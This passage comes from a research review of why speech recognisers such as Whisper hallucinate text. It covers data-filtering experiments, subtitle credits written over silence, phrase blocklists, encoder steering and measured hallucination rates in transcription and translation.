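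Removing transcripts with repeated lines cut the error rate by 14.5 percentage points, even though it left the model 40% less audio to train on. Filtering uploaded transcripts by comparing them with machine transcripts cut it by 16.5 points and discarded more than half of the audio. Filtering by letter case, which OpenAI also did for Whisper's corpus, was less effective. When added to the repeated-line filter, it made the result slightly worse, but Ngo and colleagues report only one figure for each version, so a difference of 0.7 points could be chance.

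Ngo and colleagues don't divide the errors into substitutions, deletions and insertions, so how much of the improvement came from reduced hallucination can only be inferred from the kind of fault removed. A model trained on targets in which each line appears twice may learn to write lines twice, which is a form of looping. If it did so in one test clip out of seven, the extra words alone would add about 14 points to its WER. Reduced looping could therefore explain nearly all of the gain from removing repeated lines, but so could better alignment between audio and text, since they say repeated lines can cause poor alignment.

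Results from filtering by comparison with machine transcripts are even harder to interpret. This filter removes unrelated and badly timed text, which should reduce invented text in the output. It also removes partial transcripts and captions that an editor has shortened, so the model will omit fewer words. Either change improves WER, because the test sets have word-for-word transcripts.

The full pipeline, which combined several of these filters, improved results at every model size, though for short recordings the smallest model benefited most. The resulting models came close to Whisper's accuracy. The smallest scored 20.5% against 20.1% for Whisper's equivalent, and the medium-sized model scored 12.8% against 12.4%. These results include no scores on silence or music, so they don't show whether the OLMoASR models write text when no one is speaking.

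### Missing words and endless loops

The Open Whisper-style Speech Model (OWSM) project, led from Carnegie Mellon University, trains models like Whisper on public data. It tested filtering in two of its releases, with very different results.

In *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) began work on version 3.2 with 25 existing datasets totalling 180,000 hours. They first trained small models on separate parts of the collection with 0%, 5%, 15% or 25% of the worst-matching pairs removed. Some filtering helped in 20 of 33 cases, usually at the 5% level, and the unfiltered data did best in the other 13. They then removed 27,000 hours, or 15% of the total, and trained a full model with the same design as version 3.1.

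The two versions tied on short clips, with an average WER of 8.5% in English. Translation improved by about one BLEU point. Version 3.2 did better on all four test sets of long recordings, for which Tian and colleagues report deletions separately. Subtracting deletions from the total WER leaves substitutions and insertions, which would include any invented words.

| Long recordings | Total errors, v3.1 → v3.2 | Deletions | Substitutions and insertions |
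|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clear | 2.3% → 2.1% | 0.5% → 0.2% | 1.8% → 1.9% |
| LibriSpeech, difficult | 5.4% → 4.8% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 4.2% → 4.4% |
| GigaSpeech (English) | 17.8% → 13.9% | 9.3% → 3.7% | 8.5% → 10.2% |
| WenetSpeech (Chinese) | 16.4% → 15.7% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 11.3% → 13.3% |

All of the improvement came from fewer missing words, and the other errors rose on every test set. Some increase is expected, because a model that stops skipping difficult passages will transcribe some of the words in them incorrectly. But these results give no evidence that filtering reduced invented text.

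The result makes sense given the fault in the data. Long training examples in three of the datasets contained stretches of speech that nobody had transcribed, and these taught the earlier model to skip parts of a recording. Removing them cured the skipping. The E2E restaurant descriptions showed the same pattern when researchers repaired their omissions. (Version 3.2 also had restored punctuation and capitals in its targets, but Tian and colleagues saw similar gains in smaller experiments with filtering only.)

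Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM v4*, call the gain from that filtering "marginal and inconsistent", and suggest that the version 3.1 data were already fairly good. They started with much rougher data from YODAS, a collection of 370,000 hours of web speech with captions whose time stamps and language labels are often wrong. They realigned the captions with the audio and dropped recordings with doubtful language labels, which left 284,000 hours. They fine-tuned a version 3.1 model with 367 million parameters on this data, with and without a further filter that discarded the pairs whose text matched the audio worst.

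Without the alignment filter, the model often got stuck repeating a few tokens in a loop. Its WER on Common Voice exceeded 100% in nine of 11 languages, which can happen only when a model inserts many extra words. With the filter, which left 166,000 hours, WER fell to 24.3% in English and 15.7% in Spanish, and from 85.7% to 18.7% in German. The loops evidently came from the new data, because the team's starting model had scored 14.3% on English Common Voice in Tian and colleagues' tests.

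This is the most direct evidence from a large speech corpus that misaligned pairs cause hallucination, because Peng and colleagues also saw the repetition in the output. They did not test removing the same number of hours at random, though training on a smaller random sample of the same captions seems unlikely to stop the repetition.

The worst-aligned pairs had caused most of the harm, so a stricter filter that kept only 43,000 hours had little further effect. It changed the German rate to 17.4% and the English rate to 25.0%.

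On long English web presentations, the model trained without the alignment filter had a WER of 5.0%, against 4.3% with it, so the unfiltered data did much less harm there than on short clips. The cleaned YODAS examples run to 30 seconds, whereas Common Voice clips are mostly single sentences. Bad alignment may therefore have done harm mainly where the input differed from the usual training example, though Peng and colleagues do not test this.

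### A recogniser without web-scale data

If mismatched web captions cause most hallucination on silence and music, a model trained on better transcripts should seldom produce text for such audio. *Less is More* (Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial test. It describes Canary, NVIDIA's speech recognition and translation model, which was trained on 86,000 hours of speech in four languages, compared with 5 million hours for Whisper large-v3. Canary had a lower average word error rate across seven English test sets, at 6.5% against Whisper's 7.2%.

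The team also ran both models on 48 hours of music and noise and counted the characters that they wrote.

| Model | Characters per minute of non-speech audio |
|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 114.8 |
| Canary, without non-speech training | 95.6 |
| Canary, with non-speech training | 70.8 |

Even without training on non-speech audio, Canary produced 17% less text than Whisper. Its cleaner data may explain the difference, especially since Whisper had trained on segments without speech. But the two models also differ in their encoders, size and languages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the transcripts. Canary's training data also came partly from the web, with 12,000 hours from People's Speech, a corpus of internet audio.

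Canary still wrote 96 characters a minute, or about 16 English words, although it was trained on only a small fraction as much web data as Whisper. Adding 300 hours of noise, music and other non-speech sounds to its training data cut the output by a further 26%. So part of the problem seems to be too few examples of audio that calls for no text, rather than transcripts that don't match their audio. The counts are somewhat too high for all three models because some of the music contains singing. They also don't show whether a model wrote a little on every clip or a lot on a few.

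A year later, NVIDIA returned to larger training sets. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri et al., 2025) describes a successor to the first Canary, trained on 1.7 million hours of audio in 25 languages. Much of this audio had machine-written transcripts from the Granary dataset, and only 13% of the data was human-labelled. The team worried that the model could inherit hallucinations from Whisper, which had produced many of the machine-written transcripts, so they added 36,000 hours of non-speech audio with empty targets, 120 times as much as the first Canary had.

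### The Greek–English incident

Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) work for KIEFER, an Athens company that sells a Greek-English speech recogniser. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* describes their 23 rounds of training, many of them failures, and is a rare case of a company publishing what went wrong with its training data.

An early training pool contained about 40,000 pairs whose transcripts did not match the audio closely enough. According to the team, these pairs taught the model to invent fluent continuations instead of transcribing the audio, and its score on an internal hallucination benchmark rose above 100. The team does not give the size of that pool, but 40,000 pairs would be 3.4% of a later pool of about 1.17 million. The team added a forced-alignment check and a check that the word count is plausible for the clip's length, and it reports zero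 hallucination in every test since.

This causal explanation is plausible and agrees with the YODAS result, but it is brief and isn't supported by a comparison in which only the 40,000 pairs change. The claim of zero hallucination evidently doesn't cover every model they trained, because the same paper lists a Whisper-based model, used only in combination with others, that produced text for every non-speech clip in its test.

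A second fault, in another model, shows how hard it can be to trace hallucination to its source. The model began to produce stock phrases whatever the audio contained. The team ran a pre-registered ablation: they fixed the design in advance and removed one suspected ingredient at a time. Each version trained for 750 steps from the same checkpoint. On a fixed test, a model without the fault produced 17 or 18 of the phrases. The count was 24 without the added background noise and 20 without a package of short utterances and empty targets. The team attributed the fault to the package rather than the noise.

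Those counts are too small to support that conclusion. If the phrases occur independently, a count near 20 will vary by four or five by chance alone, which is the entire difference between the two versions, and there was only one run of each. The finding would also be surprising if true, because the package contained the same kind of empty target that NVIDIA added to prevent hallucination.

Later runs undermined that explanation. When the team trained a new model without the package but with a large set of machine-transcribed Greek speech, the stock phrases became more frequent. The team now blames an interaction between how they standardised the set's text and how many times they repeated it in training. Either can make identical targets more common, which fits the earlier finding that models copy wrong targets that recur. But this explanation also rests on a few runs, and a later audit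 found that the starting model already produced some of the phrases before the team trained it.

KIEFER eventually stopped trying to fix the data and instead filtered known hallucinated phrases out of the output, which reduced their count from 26 to 0. The first version of the filter had also deleted "ok" and "okay" from transcripts of real meetings. The filter removes the phrases whatever their cause, so its success doesn't show which data caused them. Outsiders can't determine this either, because KIEFER hasn't released the models or the data, and the Greek tests are private.

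### What filtering can cost

Filtering shrinks a corpus, and there is a good case for using large, messy corpora despite their faults. Radford and colleagues added recorded pub noise to clear speech and compared Whisper with 14 other recognisers, most of which had trained on LibriSpeech. Many of the others did better when the noise was faint, but Whisper beat them all once the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise. Even the smallest Whisper model roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on test sets other than LibriSpeech. A recogniser trained on messy data may therefore be more useful in noisy conditions, even if it occasionally invents a sentence.

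Ngo and colleagues compared web data with academic data more directly. They trained a 244-million-parameter model on either their filtered web corpus or the English part of the OWSM data, using the same number of hours of audio. Web data gave lower error rates with 113,000 and 226,000 hours of training, and its advantage was clearer on long recordings. With 452,000 hours, the difference on short recordings was only 0.2 points. The academic data included training material from some of the test sets, which favored it, but the model had to repeat the same 113,000 hours up to four times, which put it at a disadvantage. These results support training on filtered web data, but give little support for leaving the faults in.

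Small models may lose little accuracy when filtering reduces the amount of training audio. In another experiment, Ngo and colleagues varied the amount of distinct audio while holding the total training constant. Going from about 50,000 to 1 million hours lowered the WER of a 74-million-parameter model by 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. By comparison, removing repeated lines had lowered the WER of a model about half that size by 14.5 points. Ngo and colleagues point out that larger models may make better use of the extra audio.

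Filters can still be too strict. In *Raon-OpenTTS*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite task, text-to-speech, in which a model reads text aloud. They assembled 615,000 hours of English speech and ranked the segments by how well the transcript matched, how clean the audio was and how much of it was speech. Then they trained nine models of equal size for the same number of steps and ranked them on ten measures.

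| Segments removed | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Worst 15% on all three criteria combined | 3.4 |
| None | 4.9 |
| Worst 50% on all three combined | 4.9 |
| Worst 50% on transcript match alone | 7.6 |

Removing 15% was better than removing half, which was no better than removing nothing. The differences are smaller than the ranks suggest. On one standard test, the error rates for the first three rows were 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.3%, and on the team's own test the unfiltered data did better than the 15% filter. Kim and colleagues measured these errors by having Whisper transcribe the synthetic speech, and they excluded outputs with a WER above 100%, which they treated as Whisper's hallucinations. This may also have removed the synthesiser's worst failures from the results.

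The best amount to remove thus ranges from about 5% in most of the OWSM datasets to more than half in the OLMoASR pool. The range is wide because earlier curators had already cleaned most of the OWSM datasets, while the OLMoASR pool came straight from the web. A percentage that works for one corpus is therefore likely to be wrong for another. Removing 45% of WenetSpeech raised the error rate on short clips from 18.9% to 19.8%, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the loss of data.

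Clean audio does not guarantee an accurate transcript, or the reverse, so filtering for audio quality can discard the most useful training data. Petrocheilos and colleagues found that a common audio-quality threshold, designed for English studio recordings, would have removed 98.7% of their Greek speech, so they lowered it until it removed 10.6%. When training on Greek began to damage their model's English, 835 hours of studio-quality English did not protect its accuracy on noisy recordings, but adding 577 hours of noisy meeting speech with overlapping speakers did.

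A developer can train a model on the whole corpus first and then on its clean part. Di Gangi, Dessì and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Fine-tuning on Clean Data for End-to-End Speech Translation*, using 170,000 English talk segments with German translations. Their best model design scored 4.66 BLEU when trained on everything and 9.69 when trained only on the 116,000 pairs that passed two filters. Training on everything and then on the filtered pairs gave 10.63. A simpler version of the model scored 8.54 with or without the rejected pairs, so their harm can depend heavily on the training settings.

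OpenAI used the same order on a far larger scale to remove speaker names from Whisper's output. The method lets a model train on the full variety of the corpus and finish with the targets that developers trust most. But Di Gangi and colleagues measured only BLEU, so their result doesn't show whether the second stage also removes hallucinations that are harder to recognise than a name.

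## Subtitle phrases that recognisers write over silence and music

Filtering experiments need access to the training data, which OpenAI has not released for Whisper. Outsiders can instead examine Whisper's output on recordings that contain no words. Any words in those transcripts must come from what the model learned in training, and some are recognisable as subtitle phrases.

### A tally of invented phrases

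In a 2025 study of hallucinations caused by non-speech audio, Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on recordings that contain no speech, so any text it produced was a hallucination rather than a misheard word. They set the language to English and the temperature to zero, which makes Whisper choose the most likely token at each step. They removed loops before counting so that a phrase repeated many times in one transcript would not dominate the tally.

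From their tally, Barański and colleagues compiled a "bag of hallucinations", a list of phrases that recurred often, for software to delete from finished transcripts. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts 30,407 phrases in the full tally and 294 in the bag.

However, Zolkepli combined the tally with three other collections and found that about 90% of the invented phrases he examined had been observed only once. Many were fragments of ordinary talk, such as a remark about a vehicle's mileage. Recognisable sign-offs are therefore common in the output but account for few of the distinct phrases, and a fragment that appears once is weak evidence about the training data.

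### Deleting known phrases

Barański and colleagues also mixed non-speech sounds with speech. The correct transcripts of these recordings contain words, so they could use word error rate (WER) to test whether deleting known phrases helps. They found that it can lower WER, since the deleted words no longer count as insertions. But if the speaker really ends a 13-word utterance with "thanks for watching", deleting those three words from a correct transcript raises the WER from zero to 23%.

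A phrase list also misses many hallucinations. Zolkepli tested Whisper on 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no speech. Large-v3 produced text for all of them, but only 53.6% of its outputs exactly matched a phrase in his combined list. Roughly 18% to 22% of outputs also matched on recordings from the same collection that contained speech. Some of those were probably hallucinations, but the text alone does not show which. Zolkepli concludes that a list works only when the developer knows that the recording contains no speech.

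A speech detector can indicate whether audio contains speech, but it also makes mistakes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that Silero, a widely used detector, classified only 37% of short windows of whispered speech as speech, and that discarding the other windows lost whispered words. Another detector, TEN, classified 79% as speech and lost much less of the speech.

### Credits and sign-offs in other languages

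*The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes a discussion in Whisper's GitHub repository about a credit, "Translation by Nancy Qunqar", that appears when Whisper transcribes complete silence as Arabic. Other users reported a 2017 subtitling credit for the German broadcaster ZDF and a Romanian reminder to like and subscribe. One commenter got the German for "thank you very much" instead of the ZDF credit, so silence does not always produce the same text, even in one language.

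Another user made the German test easy to repeat by using 23 seconds of computer-generated silence, which had no background noise that Whisper could have mistaken for speech. The user told Whisper that the language was German, and the entire transcript was a credit saying that ZDF had commissioned the subtitles in 2017. The user also pointed to a mathematics video from ZDF's youth service, funk, that ends with this credit.

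Subtitle credits also appear in transcripts of real conversations. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports hallucinations in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. One of the four transcripts ended with "Subtitles by" and a name. The hallucinations in the other three had no obvious link to subtitle files. In one, an interviewee described her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence about a beloved wife. The investigators found no pattern in when such sentences appeared.

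The longest example comes from the GDELT Project, which analyses news from around the world. Its *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* reproduces part of Whisper's English output for an Amharic news broadcast from 2011. About ten minutes in, large-v1 began to write messages thanking viewers for watching. Starting just before the twelve-minute mark, it wrote "please subscribe to my channel for more videos like this" 39 times in 18 minutes. Large-v3 wrote different sign-offs, about leaving questions in the comments and seeing viewers in the next video.

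The GDELT Project takes this as evidence that OpenAI relied on YouTube and made no effort to fix the problem. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI used YouTube, since a television news programme from 2011 is unlikely to have asked viewers to subscribe to a channel. But the fact that the error remains doesn't show that nobody tried to remove it.

The 39 repetitions are also not independent errors. Whisper processes long recordings in windows of up to 30 seconds and, by default, gives the decoder the text from the previous window, so one invented sign-off makes another more likely. The GDELT Project does not say whether anyone was speaking during these passages, and Whisper may have failed to recognise the Amharic. In Zolkepli's test on 20 Amharic clips, large-v3 made more character errors than there were characters in the correct transcripts. The broadcast shows what Whisper writes when it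 gets little usable information from the audio, whether or not the audio is silent.

### How a credit ends up over music

A subtitle file is a list of short texts, each with a start and end time. Subtitlers who credit themselves usually do so where there is no dialogue, often during the closing music. One participant in the GitHub discussion suggested that Whisper had learned to associate silence with copyright notices because so many videos end this way.

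This could happen in Whisper's pipeline, which cuts recordings into 30-second segments. For example, a video's last spoken line might end at 9:58, followed by closing music from 10:00 to 10:10, with a credit from 10:02 to 10:07. The first 20 segments would contain all the speech and its subtitles, and the last would contain only music, with the credit as its target. Whisper pads short inputs to 30 seconds with digital silence. If the training pipeline did this too, the model would have been trained to output the credit for ten seconds of music followed by 20 seconds of silence. That would help to explain why digital silence produces credits, even though few videos end in complete silence.

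Removing near-duplicate transcripts, as Radford and colleagues did, may not remove the credits. Two videos can have the same last line but otherwise different subtitles, so a filter that compares whole transcripts would keep both. Filters for machine-written text would not help either, because a credit is usually a sign that a person wrote the subtitles.

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French corpus whose builders deleted lines such as "subtitled by" from YouTube subtitles because they had seen Whisper write a credit for the volunteer subtitling community Amara over silence. They noted that the credits appear in the final seconds of the videos, which is consistent with the explanation. Only 4,293 of the 6,729 hours of audio that passed their main filters contained speech, so even in carefully selected subtitled videos, more than a third of the audio was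 silence or music over which a credit could appear.

The builders were collecting transcripts to train a text language model, so they did not test whether a recogniser trained on the cleaned pairs would output no text over silence or music.

### What a phrase reveals about the corpus

An output is stronger evidence of what was in the training data if the model would be unlikely to produce it otherwise. A model could hardly produce a particular translator's name, in the standard form of a subtitle credit, by chance. OpenAI trained the original Whisper decoder only on transcripts, so its names must have come from them. The Arabic credit is therefore very strong evidence that the corpus included subtitle files crediting this translator. The dated ZDF credit is nearly as strong, especially since the same wording appears in a public video.

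It is less certain that those credits were paired with silence or music, since Whisper could also have learned the name from credits shown over dialogue. But Whisper writes the name when given silence, and subtitlers have a good reason to put credits where nobody is speaking. The most plausible explanation is therefore that the training data paired the credits with audio that contained no speech.

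"Thanks for watching" is weaker evidence that audio was paired with the wrong text, because a model could also learn the phrase from accurate transcripts that appear too often in the training data. In that case, checking whether each transcript matches its audio would not remove the phrase.

"Thank you" is even weaker evidence of what a model was trained on. It is a short, common and complete phrase, so a decoder with little information from the audio might produce it whatever the training corpus. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, an investigation of the model's internal workings, found that the decoder on its own acts as a weak language model. *Beyond Word Error Rate* describes two short Spanish clips in which Whisper replaced everything the speaker said with a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias". Because both clips contained speech, an association between silence and closing credits cannot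 be the whole explanation. Recognisers from other developers write some of the same stock phrases, which could reflect either similar web data or this general preference for common text.

It is harder to tell where large-v3 learned a phrase, because large-v2 wrote most of its training transcripts. A credit in its output could come from a subtitle file, from a hallucination by large-v2, or from both. Gladia, a company that sells transcription, argues that this kind of training multiplied the earlier model's biases five or six times for languages other than English. That figure reflects only how much data OpenAI added. Whether hallucinations became more common depends on how often they occurred in the new transcripts compared with the old ones, and Gladia does not report that comparison.

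### Why the model writes anything at all

Even if an output could be matched with certainty to a training target, the match would explain only why the recogniser chose those words, not why it wrote anything instead of ending the transcript. The corpus may contain too few empty targets, for example, or the decoder may have learned that nearly every recording has a transcript. If developers deleted every subtitle credit from the training data, a model with either problem might write "thank you" instead.

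Credits could still be part of the cause. In the invented example about silence, every sign-off took some probability away from the empty transcript. The effect of credits in practice depends on how many there are compared with the empty targets, and nobody outside OpenAI knows those numbers for Whisper.

Whisper's encoder seems able to distinguish non-speech audio from speech, so a failure to do so is probably not the cause. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, examined the vectors that the encoder produces. They found that a linear rule could separate information related to hallucination, more clearly in the deeper layers. They then changed the encoder's internal values during transcription, a technique called steering. Their best method used a sparse autoencoder to break each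 vector down into a small number of active features, then adjusted those features.

With steering, large-v3 hallucinated on 27.33% of non-speech recordings, down from 86.88%, and the small Whisper model on 14.11%, down from 72.63%. WER on speech rose slightly for both models. Aparin and colleagues did not change the decoder's weights, so the existing decoder can hallucinate much less often if it receives different signals from the encoder.

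This makes a complete lack of information an unlikely explanation, but it is consistent with the other two. A decoder could ignore a sign of silence because its training data had too few empty targets, or because it learned to output a subtitle credit in response to that sign. Steering can correct the behaviour in either case, so its success does not show which kind of training data caused the problem.

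### What a direct trace would require

With an open corpus, researchers could test the subtitle explanation in four steps:

1. Run a recogniser trained on the corpus on non-speech audio, and list the phrases that it writes repeatedly.
2. Search the training targets for those phrases, and listen to the matching audio to see whether anyone says them.
3. Count how many segments without speech have the phrase as their target, how many have other text, and how many have an empty target.
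4. Retrain the model without the mismatched copies, and train a second model after removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

The last step should measure how often each model writes the phrase over non-speech audio and how often it writes any text at all. If the phrase disappears but the model still writes text just as often, the removed pairs supplied the words but didn't cause the model to write when there was no speech. If the model also writes text less often, and the drop is larger than in the model with random removals, the pairs were part of the cause.

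Researchers would also like to know which individual pairs influenced an output. The standard definition compares a model trained on the full set of pairs $S$ with one trained without pair $i$:

$$\text{influence}(i) = \log p_S(y \mid x) - \log p_{S \setminus i}(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the silent recording and $y$ is the invented text. A large positive value means that the pair made the text much more likely. But for a phrase that recurs, each copy has little influence. In the invented silence example, deleting one of the 60 sign-offs lowers the phrase's probability only from 6% to 5.9%, while deleting all 60 lowers it to zero. A trace should therefore remove all copies of a phrase together.

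Retraining a large model once for every pair is impractical, so researchers have developed methods that estimate each pair's influence without retraining. Testing these methods requires hallucinations whose origin is already known. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024) describes how to create them in XSum, a corpus of BBC news summaries. The researchers chose four common place names, including England and London, and swapped each for an unrelated one in about half of the summaries that contained it. They altered about 2% of the 204,054 examples. If a trained model then makes the same swap, a good method should identify the altered examples as the source. This test can show that a method works on planted errors, but there is no known source to check against for a subtitle credit from the web.

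Speech researchers have used related methods to study privacy. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) presents an audit that uses sped-up speech to detect memorised training text. The audio is so hard to follow that an accurate transcript suggests the model has memorised the text. *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (2024) covers attacks that replace part of an utterance with noise to see whether the model fills the gap with a name. It proposes removing every name from the pretraining corpus, Libri-Light, as an ideal defence, and also considers removing frequently repeated phrases. Removing credits paired with silence from the training data in the same way would provide the retraining step of a trace.

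OLMoASR is probably the best place to try tracing these phrases back to training data. Ngo and colleagues released the identifiers of the audio-text pairs in both their full pool and their filtered corpus, and they list data auditing among the intended uses. A program can search the pool's 17 million transcripts for credits, and retraining the smallest model would take a manageable amount of compute. Nobody appears to have published such a trace yet. The result would apply directly only to OLMoASR, but finding thousands of credits over closing music would make the same explanation more credible for Whisper.

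OWSM v4 uses YODAS, a collection of YouTube speech. *YODAS* (2024), which describes the first version, warns that neither manual nor automatic subtitles always match what people say. The latest version, described in *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026), has 1.1 million hours of audio in 147 languages with time-stamped subtitles. People wrote only 3.7% of these subtitles, down from 20% in the previous version, and YouTube's software generated the rest.

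Speech recognition software transcribes sign-offs such as "thanks for watching" when presenters say them, but it should not add a subtitler's credit, which is not normally spoken. If the credits in Whisper's output come from subtitle files written by people, a recogniser trained from scratch only on YouTube's automatic subtitles should seldom write credits over silence, though it might still write sign-offs. If it did write credits, the most likely explanation would be that YouTube's own recogniser had hallucinated them first.

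Chen and colleagues measured only error rates on speech, so they did not run this test. They started from an OWSM v4 model, which had already been trained on older YODAS subtitles. In six of seven languages, the error rate was lowest when they kept even the pairs whose text and audio matched worst. The previous version of YODAS had needed heavy filtering to prevent failed training runs. They suggest that YouTube's automatic subtitles have improved, but accurate subtitles for speech are not evidence of what a model will write when nobody is speaking.

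## Hallucination on real speech and translation, and causes other than the data

Most recordings that people want transcribed contain speech. In these, invented sentences appear among correct ones, and their wording tends to reveal less about the training data than a subtitler's credit does. Studies of ordinary speech and translation are therefore better evidence of how often models hallucinate in use, but weaker evidence of why.

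### Whisper on recorded interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper on nearly 40 hours of interviews, cut into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, spoke in 5,335 clips, and people without it spoke in the other 7,805. The researchers transcribed every clip twice in the spring of 2023, then checked by hand the clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the correct transcript. In one clip, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". One transcript went on to describe softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other described dipping sticks in egg wash.

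The paper gives the hallucination rate as both "roughly 1%" and 1.4%. Both are right, because the first is a share of transcripts and the second is a share of clips. Whisper invented text in at least one of two runs for 187 of the 13,140 clips, or 1.4%. Over both runs, it produced 312 transcripts with invented text out of 26,280, or 1.2%, which is the rate to expect when transcribing a clip once.

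Even that count is probably too low. The method finds only hallucinations that change from one run to the next, and a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching" is more likely than most to appear in both runs, so the study may miss many of the phrases that point most clearly to subtitle files. It also excludes transcripts that switched into another language.

The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful, which is about one in 220 of all the transcripts. Half of the harmful ones described violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. Others invented names, family relationships or illnesses, and 8% of the 312 imitated a video presenter or linked to a website.

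Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the clips from people without it. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were a cause, since a speech detector found no voice in 41% of the average aphasia clip but only 15% of the average clip from the other group. The study found a modest link. Among speakers with aphasia, clips with hallucinations were 42.4% non-vocal and clips without them 40.6%. In the main regression, a difference in pauses as large as the one between the two groups would raise the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten extra spoken words would raise them by about 75%. The share of silence had no statistically significant effect in two further regressions, although the length of the silence in seconds did in four others. Pauses are one of several triggers, and most of the hallucinations in this study followed speech that Whisper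 had transcribed well.

Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 clips. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they chose the clips because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser might fail on different ones.

### Seven recognisers on earnings calls

Recognisers from other developers also hallucinate. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested four Whisper-based models and three from NVIDIA on English earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. Two annotators independently listened to each clip and marked any words with no phonetic basis in the audio, and a third settled disagreements.

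| Recogniser | Clips with hallucinations | WER | Hallucinations that match its ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| CrisperWhisper (large-v2, trained further) | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
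| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |

These rates are higher than everyday rates because the team ran all seven models on 57,390 clips and kept only the 3,611 on which the transcripts disagreed most. If the models had invented nothing in the other clips, their rates over the whole collection would be between about 1% and 3%. The true rates must be somewhat higher, but this minimum is close to what Koenecke and colleagues found. Very short clips also raise the figures. In a test subset limited to clips longer than a second with at least three words, the average rate was 22.6%, compared with 33.6% in the rest.

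Thirteen phrases appeared in every model's list of hallucinations, among them "you", "okay", "thank you", "yeah" and "question". This overlap is weak evidence of shared web data, because four of the seven models are versions of Whisper, and some of the shared phrases, such as "the", "and" and "that", are so common that any seven lists might contain them. "Question" and "ahead" are typical of the calls themselves, where an operator tells callers to go ahead with their questions, so a model could learn to expect such words from accurate transcripts of similar calls. Unlike a translator's name, these phrases are not evidence of a mismatched pair in the training data.

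### Translation without planted errors

Translation models rarely hallucinate on clean, familiar text, which is why many researchers plant errors or distort the input. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) studied hallucinations without doing either. They trained a German–English model on two thirds of a corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate about 1.3 million sentences from the remaining third, after filtering out doubtful pairs. They then used several detectors to select 3,415 suspicious translations for professional translators to read.

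The translators found 294 hallucinations: 86 loops, 90 translations mostly unrelated to the source and 118 completely unrelated to it. These were 9% of the suspicious translations and 0.02% of all 1.3 million translations, though the detectors probably missed some hallucinations.

The 118 wholly unrelated outputs contained only 44 different sentences. One of them, "The staff were very friendly and helpful", was the model's translation of a German sentence about opening hotel room windows to enjoy the view. In the experiments with planted pairs, models copied repeated wrong targets word for word. Here only four of the 44 sentences were exact copies of a training target, although the other 40 contained long stretches that occurred often in the training data. The wording evidently came from the data, but a search for whole copied sentences would have missed those 40. The overlap also does not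 show that the training pairs were wrong, since many hotel reviews do praise the staff.

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, studied M2M-100, a family of models trained on 7.5 billion sentences from the web in 100 languages. Hallucination rates were well above 10% in some translation directions, mainly for languages with little training data and for translation out of English. Some of the invented text was toxic, and the researchers traced it to the training data. When one model hallucinated, another with the same data and architecture seldom did better, but a different kind of system often translated the sentence properly. Much of the cause is therefore something the models in the family share, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of their data from that of their architecture.

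Language models used as translators go wrong in other ways. When the 2023 version of ChatGPT made errors in the same study, it mostly wrote in the wrong language, added extra text or did not attempt the translation. It was trained mainly on ordinary text rather than translation pairs, so mismatched pairs are a less natural explanation for its errors.

Newer models still hallucinate in languages that are scarce in their training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes language models that often invented translations involving Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, in many cases for an entire set of medical conversations. Many of the invented translations had religious themes. A likely reason is an unbalanced corpus, since religious texts make up much of the written material in some small languages. Such a corpus can cause errors even if every text in it is accurate.

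Prompts also affect hallucination rates. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), people checked translations by five language models between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of Bangladesh and India. Prompts with dialect-specific hints gave hallucination rates of about 13% to 14%, compared with 15% to 17% for other prompts. The difference is small but appeared in all five models. Such rates need careful interpretation because definitions of hallucination vary. For example, *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the translation instruction, including leaving a phrase untranslated.

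### Distribution shift

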